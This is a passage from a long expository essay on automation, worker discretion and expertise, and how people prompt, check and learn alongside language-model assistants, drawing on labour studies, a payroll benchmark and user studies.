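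Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from a guide for teachers based on 60,000 samples of text. The guide scores each word as 10 × (log₁₀U + 4), where U is roughly how often the word occurs per million words, reduced for words that appear in only a few subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" about a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted the score from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise. After some corrections for simple words that are rare in print, such as "mop", they averaged the scores over the words in each task and then over the tasks in each occupation.

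This measure is crude, as its inventors admit. It gives too low a score to jobs described in ordinary words, such as a physicist who "devises procedures for physical testing of materials", or executives, whose descriptions often use phrases like "prepare plans". But occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 16% more in 1980 and 31% more in 2018 (in logarithmic terms), and a good part of the difference remained after the researchers allowed for education.

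Next they compared the tasks in the US Department of Labor's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in its 2018 successor, O*NET, for 303 occupations. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used a language model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They treated two tasks as the same if their numbers were close enough, and chose the cut-off by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. They counted 1977 tasks with no match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no match in 1977 as added.

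Some of the results are debatable. For file clerks, the method classes keypunching data onto cards as a removed task and entering data into computer systems as a new one, though a clerk who had done both might well consider them the same job on a better machine.

The kind of task that software takes over matters as well as the number. Suppose a job has four tasks that score 1, 1, 3 and 5, an average of 2.5. If software takes over the two that score 1, the average rises to 4, but if it takes over the other two, the average falls to 1, even though the job loses half of its tasks in both cases.

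Across the 303 occupations, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in expertise was associated with about 1.8% higher pay and about 5% lower employment, after controlling for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. By contrast, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and workers.

### Two kinds of clerk

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks compiled lists of stock, worked out prices, and checked goods against specifications. Computers took over much of this work in both jobs. The accounting clerks still had to sort out problems that required specialised knowledge, while the inventory clerks still had to count, weigh and shelve the stock, which takes less training than the work they had lost.

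| Occupation in the United States | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018, the number of accounting clerks had fallen by 31% and their pay had risen by 39% after inflation, compared with a rise of roughly a quarter for American workers overall. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled and their pay fell by 13% after inflation.

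What happened to the inventory clerks fits Braverman's prediction. He expected the same for accounting clerks, but their pay is hard to reconcile with his claim that clerical workers were becoming an interchangeable mass.

Autor and Thompson argue that the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people were qualified for what remained of the job. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that employers simply needed fewer clerks. They assume in their model that when an occupation becomes more productive, demand for its output rises enough to keep employment from falling. That may not be true of bookkeeping, since a firm needs only one set of books. If software doubles what each clerk can do and firms want only 40% more bookkeeping, they need 30% fewer clerks (1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7), which is close to the actual fall. It seems at least as likely that employers needed fewer clerks as that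 they couldn't find enough qualified people.

The rise in pay is also ambiguous. Most people working as clerks in 2018 had not been clerks in 1980, and if employers let the least experienced go first, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Autor and Thompson looked for both effects, higher pay for the same people and a change in who did the job. They found signs of each, but their data were not precise enough to separate them.

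They also ran a test that comes closer to the effect of automation. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if all of its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared, then checked whether pay and employment moved in the direction this implied. Pay did, both in occupations that would have gained expertise and in those that would have lost it. Employment showed no clear relationship until they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and operators of office machines. They had some reason to leave these out, because the model assumes that every job includes work a machine can't do, and these jobs apparently had very little. But a theory of what automation does to employment should also account for the jobs that automation nearly abolished. The results for pay are considerably stronger than those for employment.

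### How much say British employees have

Pay and expertise are only indirect evidence about control. For more than thirty years, researchers in Britain have measured it more directly by asking people how much they decide for themselves, in a series now called the Skills and Employment Survey. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* (Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the latest wave, conducted face to face, mainly in 2024.

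To measure what the researchers call task discretion, interviewers asked employees how much influence they personally had over how hard they worked, which tasks they did, how they did them, and the quality standards they worked to. The first three questions are mostly about control over the steps, while the one about quality standards is closer to control over the result. Answers ranged from "a great deal" (4) to "not much at all" (1). The researchers averaged the four scores, rounded to the nearest whole number, and counted a 4 as high discretion.

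The survey's team, writing for the IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, reported that 62% of employees had high discretion in 1992. The share fell sharply by 2001, stayed at a similar level until 2012, when it was 44%, and then fell again, to 34% in 2024.

The two-thirds of British employees who don't count as high can still have a say in their work. Someone who answers "a great deal" to one question and "a fair amount" to the other three averages 3.25, which rounds down to 3 and doesn't count as high. Some of the fall will come from people who went from a great deal of influence to a fair amount.

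The fall is too large to be an accident of sampling, given that 2,824 people took part in the latest wave and 3,200 in 2012. But only 32% of those selected for the latest wave took part, and the researchers can correct for only some of the differences between people who agree to an interview and people who don't.

In the 2024 survey, 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where staff could give their views, but only 28% thought they had much say in decisions that affected how they did their job. Just 7% worked in teams that decided how to do their tasks and also had a substantial say over their own members, leaders or targets. By these measures, most employees have little control over the goal, and the spread of consultation meetings hasn't increased it.

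Discretion seems to matter to people. Among employees with high discretion, 64% were very or completely satisfied with their jobs, compared with 46% of other employees. Those with high discretion were also more likely to have suggested improvements to how the work was done. Gallie and colleagues don't claim to have proved that discretion caused these differences, and better jobs may offer both discretion and other advantages.

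Comparable figures for the rest of Europe are much less informative about whether autonomy is rising or falling, because they cover only one year. In 2022 the EU's Labour Force Survey included special questions on job skills, some of them about how far people could influence how they did their tasks. The *Autumn Skills Bulletin* from SOLAS, the Irish state agency for further education and training, uses the answers to compare workers in different occupations and industries. It also looks at whether people with more autonomy have less standardised or repetitive work, which is useful to know about jobs that software has reorganised.

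### Knowing more and deciding less

Employers pay for expertise, the knowledge a job requires, when that knowledge is scarce. They can keep paying for it while reducing workers' discretion, which is what workers are allowed to decide.

A hypothetical clerk used to enter a hundred supplier invoices a day. She decided which to do first, how carefully to check each one, and when to ring a supplier. Software now posts ninety-five and sends her the five that don't match their orders. She needs to understand contracts, deliveries and tax to resolve these, so her employer can't easily replace her and pays her more. But the system also queues the five invoices, sets a deadline for each, makes her choose a reason from a list, and passes anything above €500 to a manager. She would probably give lower answers than before to all four of the survey's questions, even though her expertise and pay have risen.

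The software could match invoices without any of this. The firm could let her decide the order of her work and raise her limit to €5,000, which would be closer to what Zuboff recommended. Employers may have good reasons for setting a low limit, including preventing fraud, but it is still their choice.

The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, but they don't prove that many people are in this clerk's position. Autor and Thompson's data cover American occupations between 1977 and 2018, while the survey covers British employees between 1992 and 2024. Gallie and colleagues' published comparison of occupations groups administrative staff with skilled manual and personal service workers, so it can't be compared directly with the American figures for accounting clerks.

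Neither source isolates the effect of software. Between 1977 and 2018, American employers also moved work abroad, hired better-educated staff and reorganised whole departments, and any of these changes could have removed a task from a job description. The test based on routine tasks narrows the possible causes, but routine work is also the easiest kind to send abroad. The British study didn't test what caused the fall in discretion. The latest decline was especially marked among care workers, sales staff and associate professionals, a group that includes technicians, and the years since 2017 included Brexit and the pandemic. Computers alone don't easily explain the timing, since employers kept buying software between 2001 and 2012, when discretion held steady.

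To separate the effect of software from other influences, researchers would have to follow the same clerks while their employer introduced a system in some offices a year or two before others. They would need to record the clerks' pay, the decisions they made, and what they could do without the system, because a clerk whose job description now calls for more expertise may be relying on the software for it.

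## Prompting in ordinary language

Accounting software gives a clerk a fixed set of forms, so she can request only what its designers planned. A chatbot such as ChatGPT accepts anything she can type. If she writes "Depreciate the new machine", it may return a figure, a spreadsheet formula or a short program. Her request is called a prompt, and the chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time.

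### From a prompt to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or parts of longer ones. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that it gets better at predicting the next token, and then trains it further on examples of good answers. When a prompt arrives, the model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

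A language model's input usually contains more than the user typed, such as the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages and attached files. Users therefore can't always see everything that affects an answer.

Developers normally make the pick partly random, which gives more varied text. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add to 1. Suppose an answer is about to name a depreciation method, and the model gives "straight-line" (equal instalments) a probability of 60%, "declining" (a percentage of the remaining value) 30%, and "units" (a charge for each item the machine makes) 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their total, 0.46.

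| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "straight-line" | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| "declining" | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| "units" | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely word. At any higher temperature, it picks words with some randomness, and one pick can change the rest of the answer because the model predicts each new word from the text before it.

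Some variation can remain even at a temperature of zero. Computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the chips that run language models may change the order depending on how many requests they are handling. The difference can change the next word only if two words are almost equally likely, but after that the answers may have little in common. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article from a software security firm, adds that the same prompt can give different results after the developer updates the model.

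A model writes a formula or a program the same way it writes a sentence, token by token. But if it writes =12000/60 and the user pastes this into Excel, Excel does the division. Some chatbots can also run a program the model has written and add the result to the text before the model continues. In both cases, the older, deterministic layers compute the result.

Developers can also block tokens that would break a rule. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a map-making tool that uses this method, so the model can only write colours as valid six-character codes. Like the checks in accounting software, this guarantees the right form, but the map may still come out in a colour the user didn't want.

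### Sixteen readings of one request

If the firm's owner said "Depreciate the new machine" to an experienced bookkeeper, the bookkeeper would either know what the owner meant or ask. The request leaves at least four questions open. Should the firm charge the same amount each year or 25% of the remaining value? Should it start in April, when it bought the machine, or in May, the first full month? Will the machine be worth nothing at the end of its useful life, or could the firm sell it for €1,500? Is the figure for the books or for tax? With two possible answers to each of these questions, the request has 16 readings.

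Eight of these are for the books. The table gives the first calendar year's charge on the €12,000 machine, which has a life of sixty months.

| Method | First month charged | No resale value | Resale value of €1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal instalments | April | €1,800 | €1,575 |
| Equal instalments | May | €1,600 | €1,400 |
| 25% of remaining value a year | April | €2,250 | €2,250 |
| 25% of remaining value a year | May | €2,000 | €2,000 |

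With the percentage method, the resale value only determines when the firm stops charging depreciation, so it doesn't affect the first year. The tax rule in this example settles the other three questions, so all eight tax readings should come to €3,000. The sixteen readings therefore give seven different amounts, the largest more than twice the smallest, and the arithmetic for each is correct.

A language model may reply with a clarifying question, a list of its assumptions, or just "€1,800". If it gives only the figure, the user doesn't learn that the request had other interpretations, and someone who doesn't know that accounting and tax rules differ has no reason to ask about them.

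In the accounting package, whoever set up the asset class "Machinery" had settled the same questions for the firm, and the bookkeeper could look up the answers. A chatbot's answers to them come from patterns in its training text, the developer's instructions and perhaps chance. Since no person made these choices for the firm, the bookkeeper can't ask anyone to explain them.

Programmers have the same problem. Trail of Bits gives the example of asking a model to "add error handling" to code, which could mean catching errors as they occur, checking the data beforehand, returning an error code, or keeping a log. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) reproduces a request for all rows where a value is less than 40 "and" all rows where it is more than 53. The user evidently wanted both groups, though on a strictly logical reading no row would qualify,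 because no number is both below 40 and above 53. The model returned only the rows below 40, which fits neither reading.

### Why the same answer every time can still be wrong

Critics of language models often blame such failures on randomness. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, the programmer Isaac Van Doren tested how much of this randomness a user could remove by asking a model for a one-sentence story about a broken robot. He got the same story twice at a temperature of zero, and he could also repeat a story at a higher temperature by fixing the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random picks. He expected a model with these settings to still make all the usual mistakes when writing code.

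Removing the randomness from a model's output does not remove the ambiguity from a request. In the depreciation example, if the clerk wanted the tax figure and the model is set to give the same answer each time, she will get the wrong figure, €1,800, every time she asks.

She can remove the ambiguity by asking for "the charge in the books from April to December, in equal instalments over sixty months, with no resale value". Only €1,800 is then right, but she knows this from arithmetic and accounting, as no manual specifies what a model must do with that sentence. Van Doren considers this lack of a specification the real difference from a compiler. The specification of the Java programming language is 892 pages long, and if a program doesn't behave as specified, someone can find the fault in Java's tools and fix it. A language model's developer makes no comparable promise about a prompt, so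 a disappointing answer isn't a fault in this sense.

Van Doren also imagines a compiler that chooses at random which processor register holds each value. Its random choices, like those in the first FORTRAN compiler, wouldn't affect a program's answers, so programmers would find it just as useful.

His contrast is slightly overstated, because prompts can use terms that are already defined elsewhere. Accountants agree on what "straight-line" means, and David Chisnall, a computer scientist, points out that professions use jargon and contracts use legal language because everyday speech is so ambiguous. If a clerk writes "use the settings of the Machinery class" and the model can look up those settings, it has very little room for interpretation.

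Joshi and Fowler (2025), two software developers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, give programmers similar advice in their discussion *Conversation*. They argue that once a team has named and tested the main parts of its program, a model can reliably write routine code in those terms, but without a shared vocabulary it has to guess. They also warn that programmers find the right names largely by writing code and seeing what is awkward to express, so someone who only reviews a model's code afterwards misses most of that thinking.

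### A number or a formula

If the chatbot replies "€1,800", the clerk can check the figure only by working it out herself. If it replies =12000/60*9, she can see the cost, the sixty months and the nine months, and notice that the formula leaves out any resale value. She can paste the formula into a spreadsheet, get the same answer next week, and change 60 to 48 if the owner decides the machine will last four years instead of five.

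A model can also write out its reasoning next to a number. This helps, but the reasoning is generated text too, and the number doesn't have to follow from it the way a spreadsheet's result follows from its formula.

Sarkar describes a mistake that a user could see in the code but not in the number it produced. A user asked how many Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, New Orleans had won. The model wrote code that counted the games played in New Orleans, using the label "Host City". The number could have looked plausible, but anyone who reads "Host City" can see the mistake, even without being a programmer.

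In another of his examples, a function was meant to return the average length of the words in a list that contain a given piece of text. For the list "cat", "catalogue" and "dog" and the text "cat", the answer should be 6, the average of 3 and 9. The model's function multiplies the length of "cat" by the number of matches and divides by the number of words in the list, which gives 3 × 2 ÷ 3 = 2. This mistake is harder to see in the code, but a test with three words exposes it.

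Microsoft learned something similar from Flash Fill, an Excel feature that works out how to rearrange text from a few examples. According to Sarkar, Flash Fill originally gave users only the results. Microsoft later extended it so that users could also see and check the formula in some cases.

Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, advises against asking a model to calculate anything that ordinary software can calculate deterministically. He says people can ask a model to write code for the calculation, but should do even that more than once. If they do want a number directly from the model, they should ask at least three times to see how much the answer varies. *Fragments* (2026), a later set of notes on Fowler's website, extends the advice to rules. Models handle fuzzy rules well, but writing a truly objective rule in a formal, deterministic form gives more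 assurance.

Asking a model the same question three times measures only the random variation in its answers. Suppose the clerk wants the tax figure, but the model interprets the depreciation request as asking for the book figure in 90% of runs. All three runs will agree on the wrong reading 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Payroll to the nearest cent

Payroll is a good test of exact calculation because employees notice small errors, which may also bring tax penalties. In *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems*, Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) invented five payrolls of increasing difficulty, each with 100 employees, and kept the correct answers in spreadsheets that the models couldn't see. The easiest payroll required one multiplication per person, while the hardest involved taxes in two states, foreign currencies, and overtime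 rates that depended on bonuses.

The researchers wrote up to four prompts for each payroll. The shortest was only a request for everyone's net pay. The next explained some column names, the third described the calculation in words, and the last supplied the formulas.

Even with the shortest prompt, every model in the published results calculated pay correctly for at least 99% of employees on the three easier payrolls. The table gives the share of employees whose pay was correct to within five cents on the two harder payrolls.

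| Model | Complex payroll, shortest prompt | Complex payroll, formulas supplied | Very complex payroll, shortest prompt | Very complex payroll, formulas supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 Auto | 85% | 100% | 0% | 29% |
| Perplexity Pro | 85% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok Auto | 12% | 99% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so often returned tables in the wrong format that the researchers left it out.

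The shortest prompt makes the models infer the rules from the column headings, so some of the failures probably come from misreading the task. Supplying the formulas removes most of that ambiguity, and it greatly improved the results of three of the four models on the complex payroll. Partial explanations were less dependable. GPT 5's score on that payroll fell from 85% to 66% when the prompt explained the columns, and stayed at that level when the prompt described the calculation in words. Even with the formulas for the very complex payroll, GPT 5 was wrong by an average of $683 per employee. Anyone who can supply all the formulas has nearly written the spreadsheet, which would apply them without error.

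Maclean and colleagues conclude that letting models use tools or write programs "significantly improved reliability" on difficult payrolls. They say they compared this with prompting alone, but their published tables cover only the four kinds of prompt, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some of the chatbots they tested can run code without being asked, and they don't report whether any did.

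The researchers also allowed no retries, so the results don't show how much a score would change if someone sent the same prompt again. Some of the figures are odd. For example, Grok's average error on the very complex payroll was exactly $28.93 with three different prompts. Overall, these 2025 models handled simple payrolls easily but not complicated ones. I would trust that broad pattern more than the ranking of the models or the effect of any one prompt.

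### The dispute over prompts and compilers

Vivek Haldar, a software engineer, argues in *LLMs are compilers* that a language model translates English into a programming language just as a compiler translates C++ into machine code. On this view, writing ordinary code could become as rare a skill as writing assembly language.

People have compared prompting to programming in a more abstract language since the first commercial AI programming tools appeared. Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) explained the comparison's appeal in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* As programming languages become more abstract, programmers think less about how the machine will run a program and more about what it should do, and a prompt seems to continue the trend. But Sarkar and colleagues concluded that the comparison fits only some aspects of the work. The tools also resemble a programming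 partner or a search engine for reusable code, and in other respects using them has "a flavour all of its own".

Someone who writes prompts has to learn by trial and error how much detail the model needs, and in what words, before it produces the program they have in mind. This problem, called "abstraction matching", is one way prompting differs from programming in FORTRAN, where the programmer can consult a manual.

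Martin Fowler, who discussed shared vocabulary with Joshi, thinks language models will change programming about as much as the first high-level languages did. But in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* (2025), he notes that he could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and get the same bugs every time, whereas a stored prompt doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. A colleague told him that programmers are moving up a level and at the same time "sideways into non-determinism".

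The developer who writes the blog duncan.dev replied that this depends on what people keep. If a programmer uses a model to write code and saves it, the variation ends there, because the saved program will run the same way from then on. The problem remains in vibe coding, where people never look at the code.

James Stanley proposes storing detailed prompts as the source and generating the code from them when needed. He compares people who generate a program and then ask for one change after another to programmers who compile their source code once, throw the source away and patch the machine code. Keeping the prompts would preserve a record of what the programmer wanted, which Naur thought code alone could not do. But it would also bring back the variation, since details the prompts leave open might turn out differently each time the code is generated.

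lelanthran (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Higher Level of Abstraction*, a blogger's post that provoked a long online argument, denies that prompting belongs in the series at all. At every earlier step, the post argues, a given input always produced the same output. A model gives only a probability of the program the user wanted, and may add things nobody requested. Suppose someone asks for a to-do list app and tests that it stores tasks. The app could pass every test while also publishing the user's passwords, because nobody thought to test for that.

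Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers the general objection in its title. He wrote that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that programmers can do the same with LLMs by using clear specifications, tests and human checks. Ordinary computers already behave unpredictably in many ways, such as in the order in which a processor runs concurrent tasks.

Commenters on lelanthran's post cited the internet, which loses pieces of data all the time and still delivers web pages intact. Others replied that the receiving computer can easily detect a missing piece and the sender can transmit it again, but a program based on a misinterpreted request can still run without errors. One commenter compared the misinterpretation to a message whose meaning changes on the way. Another pointed out that a model can't delete a database unless a person has given it access,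 so users can at least limit the damage.

I think Haldar is right that random variation doesn't disqualify prompting, and Van Doren's random compiler makes the same point. But methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts need a way to recognise a bad result. A network can check whether data arrived intact without interpreting it, while a firm that wants to catch a depreciation charge calculated for the wrong purpose needs someone who knows which purpose was intended.

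Whether prompting counts as an abstraction layer depends on what people expect from one. Like a compiler, prompting lets people use operations without seeing the steps. But a compiler chooses how to carry out an instruction whose meaning is fixed, while a language model also fills in what the instruction left out. In that respect, prompting is closer to delegating to another person. A colleague might also interpret a vague request differently on different days, but can remember the firm's habits, ask a question, and explain the choice afterwards.

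### When people can choose how to give instructions

Ziegler and colleagues watched what people did when they could either write prompts or use menus and sliders. They asked 18 people, two-thirds of them data journalists, to reproduce maps from *The Washington Post*. Each participant used three tools, in varying order and with a different map each time. One was the researchers' own program, cartokit, in which users click on menus and the software writes the code. Another was cartokit with an added prompt box connected to the GPT-5 model. The third was the chatbot GitHub Copilot, also with GPT-5, which participants could use only by prompting.

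| Tool | Finished within 30 minutes | Median time | Average workload (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus only | 18 of 18 | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| Menus and prompts | 18 of 18 | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| Prompts only | 9 of 18 | Over 30 min (estimated) | 10.0 |

When both methods were available, participants made 181 of 2,946 edits by prompt, or about 6%. This share overstates how often they prompted, since one prompt could produce several edits. They wrote 55 prompts, about 2% of all the separate instructions they gave.

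The large gap in completion doesn't show that menus are generally better than prompts. The researchers designed cartokit for this kind of map, and its users could never produce a broken program. Copilot can write almost any program, including ones that don't run, and participants had to copy its code into another website to see the map. A tool that ran and corrected its own code might have done much better. The choices people made in the combined version are more informative, but they also depend on how well the menus suited the job.

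With Copilot, people tended to ask for large changes and could lose what they already had. One participant had a map on which the size of each symbol represented a power plant's capacity. When the participant asked for the symbols to have different colours, the new version had the colours but no longer the sizes. Another, whose map disappeared after a bad prompt, said, "I felt like I had no control of what was going on." More than half of the participants had code at some stage that displayed nothing. Those with little programming experience could then tell the model only that the code didn't work.

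Each menu action made one small change that people could see and undo. The menus also listed what was possible, so users could recognise an option instead of having to describe it. This later helped them write prompts. Four of the less experienced participants finished the task with Copilot, and three of those four had already used a version of cartokit, where they could pick up terms such as "choropleth" (a map that shades each area according to a number).

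People used prompts mainly for repetitive work, such as giving a second map the same style as the first, and then checked the result in the menus. One participant asked for data grouped "by increments of 0.25", saw in the menu that the model had switched to a setting called "Equal Interval", and guessed that the word "increment" had caused the switch. Such a misreading would have been harder to identify from the map alone.

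Another way to keep control is to edit a description of the existing program. *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (Tang, Smith and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool in which GPT-4o summarises a piece of code in one to three sentences. A summary might read "Charges the cost in equal instalments, starting in the month of purchase." The user changes "of purchase" to "after purchase", and the model changes the code to match. Users can also type a direct instruction, such as "start a month later".

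Fifteen developers, ten of them graduate students, worked on three tasks and could switch between giving direct instructions and editing summaries. They gave direct instructions 63% of the time. Changes succeeded 84% of the time when developers used only direct instructions (48 of 57), 93% when they only edited summaries (40 of 43), and 80% when they mixed the two (28 of 35). These differences could easily be due to chance. The developers also chose the method themselves and tended to prefer summaries for small changes, which may have been easier.

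Developers rated the summaries as significantly more helpful for understanding the code, and direct instructions as easier to write. They reported no significant difference in how much control they felt, but in interviews they described control differently. Some felt in control when they could say what they wanted quickly and in their own way. Others cared more about keeping the model from changing the rest of the program, and liked being able to leave most of a summary's words unchanged.

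One developer complained that even the model's summaries of the code were worded differently each time, which made it hard to tell what had changed in the program itself.

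## Studies of people working with AI assistants

An AI assistant is a language-model tool that answers questions or drafts text one request at a time, and a person decides what to do with the output. Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting package includes one. The assistant reads the supplier's invoice for the €12,000 machine and suggests the category "Repairs". If the bookkeeper accepts the suggestion, the firm charges the whole €12,000 to this year instead of €1,800 and understates its profit by €10,200. The machine never appears in the asset register and the trial balance still agrees, just as when a clerk makes the same mistake.

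The bookkeeper could have rejected the suggestion and picked "Machinery" in a few seconds. A person who approves drafts has, in principle, as much control over the result as one who writes the entries, but their actual control depends on whether they check the drafts, know enough to spot a mistake, and have a job that gives them the time and authority to correct it.

### What workers say about checking

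For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described up to three real tasks. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines. Participants reported whether they had thought critically about each task, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether the AI had made six kinds of mental work easier or harder.

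Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of 936 tasks, or 59%. They were less likely to say so when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves or judge the output. Confidence in the AI had the strongest association of the three. Each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds is equivalent to going from a 60% probability to about 43%.

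For each of the six kinds of mental work, people said in most of their answers that AI reduced the effort. The share was lowest for evaluating quality, at 55%, compared with 69% to 79% for the other five, and in 16% of answers people said evaluating had become harder. Lee and colleagues describe a move from producing to checking, in which people spend less effort finding information and more verifying it, and less effort solving a problem and more fitting the AI's answer to their needs.

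Explaining why they didn't check, 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial, 44 lacked time, and 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject. A sales representative who risked losing their job by missing a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the result. The quota largely prevented this person from checking, even though nobody had forbidden it.

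The main weakness is that nobody examined the participants' work, and a person who remembers thinking critically may still have missed an error. The researchers also acknowledge that "less effort" could mean that people thought less, or that they thought just as much with the AI's help. The association with confidence may partly reflect how easy the tasks were, since people have good reason to trust an AI with easy tasks and check its output less.

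In a later account of the findings, Microsoft Research, where most of the team worked, wrote that people naturally evaluate output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That helps only if they can tell which tasks are high-stakes, and the invoice for the machine may look much like the forty before it. Lee and colleagues also warn that people who think critically only about important tasks get too little practice at it, as Bainbridge had argued about plant operators.

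### When accountants override the software

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025). A technology company that sells AI-based accounting software supplied the transaction data.

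Accountants who adopted AI had a 55% increase in weekly client support. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or nearly three and a half hours of a forty-hour week, from routine data entry to more valuable work. Trullion, a software vendor that wrote about the study, adds that firms closed their monthly books about a week sooner and that their general ledgers became 12% more granular. A more granular ledger spreads transactions over more specific accounts, such as "Machine repairs" and "Building repairs" instead of "Repairs". This helps managers see where the money went, but the entries can still be wrong, for example if an assistant records a new machine under "Machine repairs".

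The software gave each suggested category a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it was to be right. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the suggestion anyway.

In a hypothetical month, the assistant categorises 1,000 invoices, 900 with a score of 99% and 100 with a score of 60%. If the scores are accurate, about nine of the first group and 40 of the second are wrong. An accountant who checks only the 100 low-scoring invoices, and corrects every mistake there, removes 40 of the 49 errors while examining a tenth of the invoices. The nine remaining errors could easily include the €12,000 machine. An accountant who accepts everything leaves all 49 errors in the ledger.

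People can use the scores to decide where to look, but the same software produces the scores and the suggestions, so the scores aren't an independent check. A firm that relies on them should sometimes examine high-scoring entries too.

The researchers told CFO Dive, a trade publication, that less experienced accountants may also make the opposite mistake of using too few good suggestions, which reduces their gains too. They conclude that AI augments human judgement without replacing it, and their results fit this. Some juniors who accept doubtful entries may not recognise the problem, and training would help only this group. Others may see the problem but hesitate to overrule software that their manager chose.

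The firms in the study also chose to adopt AI. If well-run or fast-growing firms adopt it first, they might have closed their books sooner and served more clients without it. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, the registration for a follow-up trial, Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this and plan to give accounting tasks to about 300 accountants, split into treatment and control groups. The survey has a similar bias, because nearly all of the 277 accountants worked for the partner company or used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Even so, 62% of accountants in the survey were worried about errors.

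### Learning a new tool with an assistant

Choi and Xie's senior accountants presumably learned to categorise invoices before software could do it for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn when an assistant can do the task. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks.

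Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. This gap would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). People with the assistant were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

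The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Losing this skill would be especially unfortunate, because it is the one a person most needs when checking an assistant's work. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

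More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, though InfoQ calls them mostly junior engineers. They were beginners only with Trio. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, but only four participants had less than four years' experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them by how they used it.

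| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
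| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and they were faster than most of the others who used it. Those who relied on it to check their code scored lowest and took the longest. They apparently used it to get rid of errors without working out what had caused them.

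The groups are very small, and the 86% comes from two people. The participants also chose their own methods. Someone curious about how Trio works will probably ask more questions and might have done well on the quiz with any method. To find out whether asking questions helps, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

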